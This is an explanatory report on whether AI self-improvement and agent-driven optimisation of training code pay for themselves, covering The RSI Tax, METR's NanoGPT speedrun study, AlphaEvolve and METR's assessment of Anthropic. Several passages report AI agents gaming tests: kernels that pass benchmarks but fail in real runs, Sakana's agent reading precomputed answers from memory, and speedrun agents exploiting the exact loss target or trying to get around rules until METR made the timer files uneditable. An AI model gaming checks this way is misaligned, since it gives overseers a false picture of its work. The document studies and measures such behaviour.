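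One side experiment comes close to a fixed-performance comparison. On ALE-Bench, the initial agent scored 1796 with Claude Fable 5 and a budget of $20 per run. The final agent, with its new harness, scored 1790 using Gemini 3 Flash, a much weaker and cheaper model, and only $5 per run. Some of the initial agent's $20 runs ended early because its prompts exceeded the model's length limit, so part of the saving came from avoiding these failures. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

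A score can also rise because an agent learns to exploit the test. The researchers checked for this using programs for graphics chips. An agent can write programs that look fast in isolation but are slow or crash in a real training run. The initial agent produced such programs in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. The final and human-built agents differ by only about three cases, but there is no sign that self-improvement made the exploitation worse.

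The eight-day run built on two years of human work, so comparing the two durations would be misleading. The run began with a stripped-down version of an agent that people had designed, and the human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites.

The main run could not show whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, because the same agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by having either the version from step 47 or the human-built agent do the rewriting, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got near its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but three runs are too few to rule out chance. It is therefore still unclear whether the improved agent meets Sunehag's "grasp" criterion, which is that the new system needs less work for the next improvement.

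### Counting the cost of improvement

SICA's 15 rounds cost about $7,000. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, according to the news site The Decoder. The reported scores don't account for either amount. SICA's utility includes what a version spends on each problem but not the cost of creating that version. The fixed budget in AIDE² likewise limits what each candidate spends on a task but doesn't cover the search through 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the further runs they would need for firmer conclusions "prohibitively costly".

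Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, counted both kinds of spending. They gave agents a stream of tasks, as a user would, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. One stream had 105 software tasks in seven groups of 15, with the agent's learning erased between groups. The other had 89 varied tasks at a computer terminal, with no erasing. The researchers ran both streams with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and compared six methods:

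- Static, which never changes the agent.
- ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves them later.
- EvoSkill, which writes and tests reusable skills.
- Meta-Harness and RRSI, which rewrite the harness and test the new versions.
- Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN), which keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revises the note in light of any failures, and the agent reads it before later tasks. SRN never tests whether a revision helps.

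| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 54.5% | 932 million | 0 | 932 million |
| SRN | 59.2% | 950 million | 1 million | 951 million |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 947 million | 49 million | 996 million |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 904 million | 1,649 million | 2,553 million |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 957 million | 1,770 million | 2,727 million |
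| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 933 million | 2,103 million | 3,036 million |

These totals combine the tokens of two different models, so they are only a rough measure. When Zhang and colleagues compared the methods separately for each model and stream, SRN matched or beat the accuracy of Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI every time. On average it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill.

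The accuracy differences are small. SRN solved 225 of the 388 tasks, Meta-Harness 217 and Static 207, each in a single run with the tasks in one order. Another run could easily put Meta-Harness ahead of SRN, but it would not reverse the difference in token use, which is far too large. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the methods that used about three times as many tokens had no accuracy advantage that could justify the extra use.

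Few of the changes helped an agent solve more tasks with fewer tokens. SRN did so on the software tasks with GPT-6 Luna, where it solved 43 tasks instead of Static's 40 and used 12.6% fewer tokens in total. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, it solved 70 instead of 62 but used 15.7% more tokens. RRSI did worst on the terminal tasks with GPT-6 Luna, where it solved four fewer tasks than Static and used 29% more tokens, not counting those used for self-improvement.

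Leaving out the tokens used for self-improvement can reverse a comparison of token use. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used fewer tokens than SRN to do the tasks (184 million versus 214 million), but it used another 578 million to improve itself, which brought its total to three and a half times SRN's.

### Why testing takes most of the money

Verification, running old and new versions on past tasks to compare them, made up 74.8% of Meta-Harness's self-improvement cost, 78.1% of EvoSkill's and 93.6% of RRSI's. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. Srikanth and colleagues also found that testing a rewrite cost much more than proposing it.

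Testing is expensive because an agent's results vary by chance. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%. If *n* independent runs measure each version, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.5 / *n*).

With 50 runs per version, the standard error is ten points, twice the size of the gain. The experimenter needs 800 runs per version to reduce it to 2.5 points and distinguish the gain from noise. At SICA's initial $1.91 per problem, testing one new version would cost about $1,500. Running both versions on the same problems reduces the number of runs needed, but small improvements remain expensive to confirm.

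The methods in *The RSI Tax* tested changes on only two or four past tasks at a time. With four tasks, a score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the tests used many tokens but gave little information. In one round, Meta-Harness used about 600,000 tokens to test a new version after the old one had scored 100%, even though the new version had to score higher to replace it. Zhang and colleagues note that this rule was part of their own setup. The original Meta-Harness searches among many versions, and the original EvoSkill uses a fixed set of test tasks, which avoids much of the retesting. Their figures therefore describe the methods' resource use in this kind of deployment, and a version designed for it might do better.

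Using fewer tokens for verification would have narrowed the gap with SRN but not closed it. Compared with SRN, RRSI would still have used about 12% more tokens, Meta-Harness 39% more and EvoSkill 46% more, even if verification had used none. Many of the other tokens went to changes that no later task used. These unused skills, memories and harnesses accounted for between 24% (RRSI) and 64% (ReasoningBank) of self-improvement cost.

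Developers have found several ways to save money or computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it still works, and on a total of 200 only if it is among the best. AIDE² uses an expensive model to write the changes and a cheap one to test them. In *Learn Like Humans*, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026) replace repeated rounds with one pass, in which a model sorts an agent's mistakes by type and topic and writes advice for each group. They report better results than earlier self-improving agents with much less computation, though their tests used the old models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

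### When an improvement run pays for itself

Suppose an improvement run costs $500 and saves $0.02 on every later task. It pays for itself after

$500 / $0.02 = 25,000 tasks.

At 500 tasks a day, that takes 50 days. If the owner replaces the agent after 10,000 tasks, the run will have saved $200, for a net loss of $300.

A fuller calculation includes the value of extra successes and the cost of continued updates:

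tasks to break even = cost of the run / (saving per task + value of extra successes per task − cost of updates per task).

If the agent keeps updating itself at $0.015 per task, the net saving falls to $0.005 per task and the break-even point rises to 100,000 tasks. If updates cost $0.02 or more per task, the agent never breaks even. If the change also raises the success rate by one percentage point and a success is worth $5, each task gains another $0.05 on average. Without further updates, the run then recovers its cost after about 7,100 tasks.

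In SICA, the rise in performance can be worth much more than the savings in cost. If round 15's saving of $0.21 per problem is real, it would take about 33,000 problems to repay the run's $7,000 cost. Round 14 cost $0.29 more per problem than the starting agent, so it can't repay the run through savings, but it solved 36 more problems in every 100. If a solved problem is worth $10, that adds $3.60 per problem, and after subtracting the extra $0.29, the run pays for itself in about 2,100 problems. The calculation assumes that ordinary work resembles the benchmark, which favors the agent because the system selected it partly on those same 50 problems.

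In *The RSI Tax*, Meta-Harness slightly reduced the number of tokens used on tasks. On the 89-task terminal stream, it saved about 53,000 tokens per task with GPT-6 Luna and 16,000 with DeepSeek, compared with Static. The DeepSeek saving was less than 1% of the tokens used, so it could be due to chance. If the updates had stopped at the end of the stream and the savings had continued, they would have offset the tokens used for improvement after about 4,600 tasks with GPT-6 Luna and 36,000 with DeepSeek.

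### Longer deployments

A stream of only 89 tasks puts methods with high initial costs at a disadvantage, because someone who uses an agent for years can spread those costs over far more tasks. But the three expensive methods kept adding self-improvement costs throughout the stream. If they continued at the same rate, these costs would grow with the number of tasks, and a longer deployment would not lower the cost per task. To lower it, the owner would have to update the agent less often as the gains shrink, a policy that Zhang and colleagues did not test.

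SRN's advantage might also shrink over time. A note of 2,048 tokens can hold a limited number of lessons, and it can't rebuild the agent's search procedure the way AIDE² did. After thousands of tasks, a costly search might find improvements that the note can't match. Streams of about 100 tasks are too short to settle this.

About 98% of the self-improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input tokens. The provider may have cached many of these and may charge less for them. Zhang and colleagues count them in full, so the gap in cost could be smaller than the gap in tokens.

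An improvement to an agent's harness also has to keep working when the underlying model changes. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. Harness gains can therefore carry over to a different model, but their size varies widely, and Fable 5's results on MLE-Bench show that a stronger model may gain almost nothing.

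The number of tasks matters most. Once an agent has improved its harness, the owner can copy the new version at almost no cost. Saving $0.02 per task repays even $22,000 after 1.1 million tasks, which a company whose agents handle millions of tasks a day would reach in less than a day.

AI research projects are much rarer, and a higher price per project doesn't reduce the number needed to break even. If testing changes takes *k* runs of a typical task and the result saves a fraction *f* of the cost of each later task, the agent breaks even after *k* / *f* tasks, whatever each task costs. With 2,000 test runs and a 10% saving, that takes 20,000 tasks. A coding service can reach that number quickly, but no laboratory runs 20,000 month-long research projects. For such work, the agent would have to learn from shorter tasks whose lessons carry over, need far fewer tests, or find changes that save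 much more than 10%.

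## Experiments in which agents make AI training cheaper

A single large training run uses so much compute that an improvement to training code can recover its cost without being reused on thousands of later tasks. If a run costs $100 million, a change that makes it 1% cheaper saves $1 million the first time a company uses it. Researchers have therefore asked agents to make AI training faster in several experiments. They have to count the agent's own spending separately.

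### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and must reach a loss of 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Contestants may change the model's architecture, the training method and the low-level code.

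Because the target and the hardware are fixed, this is a fixed-performance comparison of training code, and halving the time halves the chip-hours. The time can fall because the program does fewer calculations or because the chips do the same calculations faster, so the record doesn't measure training compute alone. The time fell from about 45 minutes for the first version to under two minutes by April 2026, after 82 records, a 33-fold speed-up.

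In April 2026 METR classified the first 77 records, which had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, by the source and originality of each idea. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they had substantially adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times. These factors multiply to the whole speed-up, apart from rounding. Much of the early progress was therefore catching up with published research. Record 12, for example, cut the time by about 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released library.

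Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the records since. That one invention was Muon, a method of updating a model's parameters that the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

The official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to a person and an AI agent. Hiverge improved how the chips share work, Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation, and Aster improved memory access. Station changed the training schedule and discovered that one setting had had no effect in the compiled program for months, which no human contributor had noticed. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but most recent human records aren't deep either, so four cases are too few to show a difference between agents and people. The four records show that agents can contribute to well-optimised code, but the agents' developers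 did not disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

### The expenditure horizon

METR measured the cost by running its own agents on the speedrun, and published the results in July 2026. It compared the agents with human researchers using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more improvement per dollar than people below that budget and less above it. The agent's budget covers both the model and the chips used for its experiments.

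The horizon is a break-even point, so it overstates what an owner can save. Suppose that an agent speeds up a program by 1% for its first $1,000 and then finds nothing more, while people charge $2,500 for each 1%. The horizon is $2,500, but an owner who lets the agent spend that much saves nothing. The owner saves the most, $1,500, by stopping the agent at $1,000 and hiring people for any further progress. METR also proposes this maximum saving as a measure, but considers the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

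### What people need for a 1% speed-up

METR used two methods to estimate how much human work the records took. It first interviewed two contributors who had together produced 25 of the 82 records. For six of those records, with a combined gain of 9.8%, they recalled 142 hours of work, or about 14.5 hours per 1% gain. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

METR then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code changes and discussions behind each record and asked it to estimate the hours of work. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, its total was 37% below what the contributors reported, so METR multiplied all of Claude's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

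The same method gives an estimate of about 1,650 hours, worth some $250,000, for the whole speedrun. Up to about record 19, each 1% cut in training time cost around $200, not counting the research behind the borrowed ideas. The remaining $200,000 or so reduced training time by 57%, equivalent to 84 successive 1% cuts at about $2,400 each. The cost of each 1% cut hardly changed over this second period, although the code became roughly twice as fast. METR finds this surprising, because improvements would be expected to become harder to find.

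These figures are rough. The contributor of record 46 reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model's estimate, based on the short code change, was about seven hours. The correction factor of 1.58 comes from only six records and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62. That range alone would put the cost of a 1% gain between about $1,600 and $3,900.

The estimate also leaves out a lot of work. One contributor spent roughly 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that METR counted for an average record in the interviews. METR also excluded the research behind published ideas and the time of people who tried but never set a record. These omissions make human progress look cheaper than it was. METR left out the contributors' spending on chips too, but this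 matters much less. One of them spent about $3,000 on 18 records, or $170 each, compared with about $3,600 of labour for an average record.

### What the agents achieved

METR tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could run experiments in parallel on 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Because agents often declare they have finished before trying very hard, the harness prompted them to continue. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

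Training time varies by chance, and this variation can look like a small improvement. Suppose that repeated timings of an unchanged program have a standard deviation of 0.3%. An agent that runs the program 100 times and keeps the fastest time will typically see a false gain of about 0.75%. If the agent instead compares 100 averages of eight timings each, the false gain shrinks to about 0.27%, but some remains because the agent still picks the fastest average.

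When an agent claimed a version as progress, METR reran that version at least 40 times so that a lucky earlier timing wouldn't count as a gain. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the new timings, which gave both models a horizon of $0. The other four models had made real gains, with horizons from about $600 to $3,300.

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified speed-up | about 1% | about 1.5% |
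| Expenditure horizon | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Share of the speed-up worth adopting | about 50% | about 60% |

At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved about 4% with the full $10,000.

The last row of the table comes from the speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. The rejected ones accounted for a larger share of the speed-up. Opus 4.8 had kept training past the end of its schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 had frozen part of the model when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. Both tricks save time in the contest but depend on its exact target loss. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying the timings in its own training logs. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the schedule and give more of it to the final stage, which trains on longer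 passages of text.

Earlier versions of the test allowed more blatant cheating. After METR saw agents try to get around the rules, it had to move the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit, and check that the model was untrained when the clock started.

The savings on the speedrun itself are far too small to cover the cost of finding them. One training run takes 0.19 chip-hours, or about $0.57 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A 1.5% speed-up saves less than a cent per run, so it would take more than a million runs to recover $10,000. The same speed-up would save $1.5 million on a $100 million training run if the change worked there, but few of the agents' changes are likely to. The maintainer described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models, and even good ideas may not carry over from a model with 124 million parameters to one a thousand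 times larger.

### Why the agents' gains flatten

METR also calculated the horizons for two other prices of human progress, $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. At the horizon, the agent and people have made the same gain, so dividing the horizon by the human price gives the agent's gain at that budget. Doing this for each price traces part of each agent's curve.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that budget |
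|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 made nearly all its progress with the first $2,300, and the next $7,100 added almost nothing. Opus 4.8's curve flattens in the same way. Its last horizon is above the $10,000 cap, so the value there is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.

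The most likely reason is that these agents could find only certain kinds of improvement and soon ran out of them, which is the idea behind METR's "apple-picking" model. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely new combinations of the same few settings. Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after the last change it kept, without success. Once an agent has run out of these improvements, running it again mostly produces the same ideas. The human contributors also spent most of their time on failures, but they kept trying different kinds of ideas. One looked for oddities in the trained model, such as a weight that had gone to zero, and based hypotheses on them.

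METR's harness was probably wasteful, since the agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran many experiments of little value. A better harness would achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that it would raise the level at which the gains plateau. The starting code may have lowered that level because it already included the four records that agents had helped to set, so some of the improvements that agents find easily had already been made.

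The results in the table also depend heavily on the human price. METR's argument that an error in this price changes the gain from using an agent less than it changes the horizon holds at the upper end, where Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples between $2,500 and $10,000 while its gain rises by only about a tenth. At $1,000 per 1%, however, the gain falls to 0.12%, the agents are hardly worth using, and the ranking of the two models reverses. Including the omitted human work would mostly raise the price, so the agents may be better value than the main estimate suggests, though only for the same gain of 1% or 1.5%.

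A test that Anthropic gave to job applicants shows a similar pattern when time is limited. Applicants had to make a program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated chip. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants when both had two hours. With unlimited time, people could still beat it, sometimes by a wide margin. Anthropic then replaced the test with puzzles that have unusual constraints, and Claude failed them. Tristan Hume, who designed the tests, thinks Claude failed because such problems hardly appear in its training data.

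### How the starting point changes the result

Claude achieved much larger speed-ups in Anthropic's own test of training code, rising from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A 52-fold speed-up is equivalent to 393 successive 1% cuts in running time. By comparison, the whole speedrun community took almost two years to achieve its 31-fold speed-up, and Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5%.

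Much of this gap probably comes from the code that the agents received. Speed-ups multiply, so if a program lacks five standard improvements that would each make it 2.2 times faster, adding all five makes it about 52 times faster. An agent only needs to recognise which improvements are missing and add them correctly. If an expert has already made those five changes, the same agent gains nothing from them.

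This effect was strong in the speedrun, where a 1% gain cost people about $200 near the beginning and $2,500 later, although the target and the chips stayed the same. An agent that started from the original 45-minute version and reproduced the 77 records would report a 31-fold speed-up without discovering anything new.

In an earlier set of runs, which METR excluded from its results, agents appeared to reuse speedrun improvements they already knew. These runs started from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 said it would apply known speedrun improvements, then used ideas from records 14 and 19. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to records 18, 22 and 24 without mentioning a source. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78 when METR asked about them, so the later starting point was a better test of discovery.

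Every Claude model starts from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising that code, even if the starting point inflates both numbers. It doesn't show whether Claude could speed up training code that a team of experts had spent years improving. Researchers at a large laboratory write many programs that are used in only one experiment and never optimised, and an agent could save a lot of compute on these programs with standard methods. The code for the laboratory's largest training runs has probably had most of those improvements already.

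Researchers could measure an expenditure horizon on the same code by counting Claude's spending, but the horizon might be large simply because the early improvements are so cheap to find. An experiment has to start from the most advanced training code to show that agents are improving it.

### Speed-ups in kernels

Agents also optimise kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. AI training consists largely of such operations. Companies have used some agent-written kernels, including those of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In KernelBench, a test that Stanford researchers released in 2025, a model must write faster kernels for 250 pieces of ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard AI library. A kernel counts only if it produces the right outputs and runs faster than the original code by a stated factor.

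An agent can pass such a test without writing code that does the calculation. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers soon found that some of the most impressive kernels had exploited the test. It first calculated the correct answer with the original code and left it in the chip's memory, where the new kernel could read it instead of calculating it. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its claims. Srikanth and colleagues found that even a kernel that gives correct answers can fail in a real training run.

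The comparison code matters as much here as in training. In August 2025, researchers at the chip maker AMD tested an agent called GEAK against 30 kernels written by experts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that GEAK got 19 of them right and that its kernels averaged 0.92 times the speed of the experts' kernels. The same 19 kernels might have shown a large speed-up against untuned code. Agents have improved since then. In July 2026, Vamsi Boppana, head of AMD's AI business, said that some AI-written kernels were better than the most carefully hand-tuned ones, but he was describing selected cases and did not say how many attempts failed.

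### Newer models and costlier experiments

METR's expenditure study does not cover the newest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among them, and suggests that they could do better. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 performs about as well as before with 26% fewer steps on average. In the speedrun, a 26% cut in model costs alone would reduce the total by only about 3–8%, because the model accounted for just 10–30% of the cost of most runs. Opus 5 would save more if it also ran fewer useless experiments.

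A model with a wider range of ideas could achieve larger gains before they level off. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, while Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. A model so much better at exploring could plausibly also find new kinds of improvement in training code, but the games don't test that.

On 20 November 2026, METR published broader evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish, known as the time horizon, has been doubling about every 3.6 months.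 The time horizon measures task performance, and METR had noted in July that it doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on tokens or experiments. The trend therefore doesn't establish whether agents have become cheaper than people at such work.

The models did worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

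The speedrun is unusually easy to check because a trial takes less than a minute and a half and costs $0.57. An agent can run each of 650 versions once for about $370. If a trial cost $10,000, the same search would cost $6.5 million. METR points out that the effect of a new training method on the largest models may not become clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on compute. An agent could try its ideas on small models first, as human researchers do, but it would then have to judge which ones will still work at full size.

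## Efficiency gains reported from inside AI companies

Tests on small models don't show whether an agent's changes would save anything in a full-size training run. Since May 2025, Google has reported savings in its own training runs and data centres. Anthropic has mainly reported how fast its models improve, and in autumn 2026 METR examined those claims using internal data.

### AlphaEvolve

Google's agent AlphaEvolve improves whatever program an engineer gives it, rather than its own code. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the engineer marks the parts of the program that may change and writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

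1. It takes an earlier program from a database, with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the engineer has supplied.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the code.
4. The evaluation function tests the edited program, beginning with small cases so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The database stores the new program and its scores.

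AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, to generate many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. It needs only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore use about 100 compute-hours to test a single proposal.

People still do a lot of the work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that tested about 2,500 designs for probes, small programs that monitor what happens inside a model. The researchers built a test environment, tried a small run, and worked out why results on unseen data were worse than the scores AlphaEvolve had optimised. They then fixed further bottlenecks during a larger run.

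Google Cloud gives these figures for Google's own use of AlphaEvolve:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| New rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Faster matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
| Simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | No figure |

The scheduling rule deals with machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while their processors sit idle. According to VentureBeat, the rule is short enough for engineers to read and debug. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the chip circuit, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit was still correct.

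All three are efficiency gains because the jobs, the model and the arithmetic stay the same. The kernel is also a harder test than most. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the 23% as an average improvement over methods designed by human experts, so the agent did more than add standard optimisations to neglected code.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

A kernel is only one part of a training run. If it takes up a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole run gets shorter by

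*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

With *s* = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.187, so a 1% saving means the kernel took about 5% of training time. If "23% faster" means the kernel needs 23% less time, its share was about 4%. The 1% is rounded, so the share could be from about 3% to 8%.

Reducing the kernel's running time to zero would save only that share. AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the training code to save much more than 1%.

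The search also uses compute. Testing 2,500 candidates at 100 compute-hours each would take 250,000 hours. A 1% saving would recover that after 25 million hours of training, or three weeks on 50,000 chips. Timing a kernel takes far less than 100 hours, so the real search probably recovered its compute much sooner.

### One-off and repeatable savings

The scheduling rule continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's compute, but this percentage does not grow each year. If Google doubles the number of machines, the rule saves twice as many machine-hours, which is still 0.7% of the total.

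A saving is repeatable if the same method can produce another of similar size. Repeated savings on the same process compound. Cutting training compute by 1% every three months would reduce it by a third after ten years.

Compounding savings make progress accelerate only if each saving also helps the agent find the next one. Google has such a loop, because AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of Gemini, and Gemini models run AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve gets better results with better models. But a 1% saving gives the developers of the next Gemini only about 1% more training compute. If each saving made the next one 1% larger, the second would be 1.01% and the tenth only 1.09%. Gemini would have to improve for other reasons before AlphaEvolve became much more productive.

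Google has kept finding uses for the agent. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, list a more efficient circuit layout for the next generation of AI chips and a nearly 9% reduction in the storage that software takes up. AlphaEvolve also cut "write amplification", the extra data a database writes to disk for each piece of data it stores, by 20% in Google's Spanner database. These results suggest that the method works on different systems, but they don't show that AlphaEvolve can keep improving the same system. Each percentage also applies to only one component, so the effect on Google's total costs could be much smaller, as it was for the kernel.

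Customers report larger gains than Google's 1%. The payments company Klarna says, on a page advertising AlphaEvolve, that it doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines in three weeks, after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs. The difference probably comes from how well people had tuned the code beforehand, as it does between early and late speedrun records.

### Energy per query

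Google has also measured the energy its Gemini assistant uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This was 33 times less than in May 2024, which implies about 7.9 watt-hours then.

The measurement covered the power that machines drew in normal service, including machines on standby and the cooling of the buildings. AI chips accounted for 58% of the energy, ordinary processors and memory for 25%, idle machines for 10% and data-centre overhead for 8%. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the full figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put an average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025, but he did not say what that covers, so his figure can't be compared with the measured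 one.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. These multiply to 32, which leaves almost none of the gain to be explained by hardware. Google installed more efficient chips over the years, and the paper lists them among the likely causes. Either the chips made little difference in these twelve months, or their effect is included in the other two factors.

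The factor of 23 also depends on how prompts are divided among models, not only on how efficient each model is. To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues rank the assistant's models by average energy per prompt, then use the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose a large model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.3. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 60% to 40% and neither model becomes more efficient, the median drops from 8 to 0.3 watt-hours, a 27-fold reduction. The average drops by only 31%, from 4.92 to 3.38 watt-hours.

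Google moved work to smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which it trains to imitate larger ones. This is a real efficiency gain if the smaller model's answers are as good, but the reported measurements don't hold answer quality constant. They also leave out training, and they cover short text prompts rather than agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Elsworth and colleagues do not separate the work of AI from that of human engineers. The methods they list include activating only part of a model for each prompt, using less precise numbers, and having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. People had developed all of these before May 2024. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time can't have contributed, since the figures exclude training. Even if AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had applied fully to Gemini prompts, it would account for a factor of about 1.007 in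 the 33-fold saving. The largest measured saving in this area therefore seems to be almost entirely human work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic is the one company where outsiders have tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research as a whole. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens for the work.

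METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

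The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and other causes account for 20% of that, or 0.18. Without AI, progress would then be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the rate by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall speedup is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

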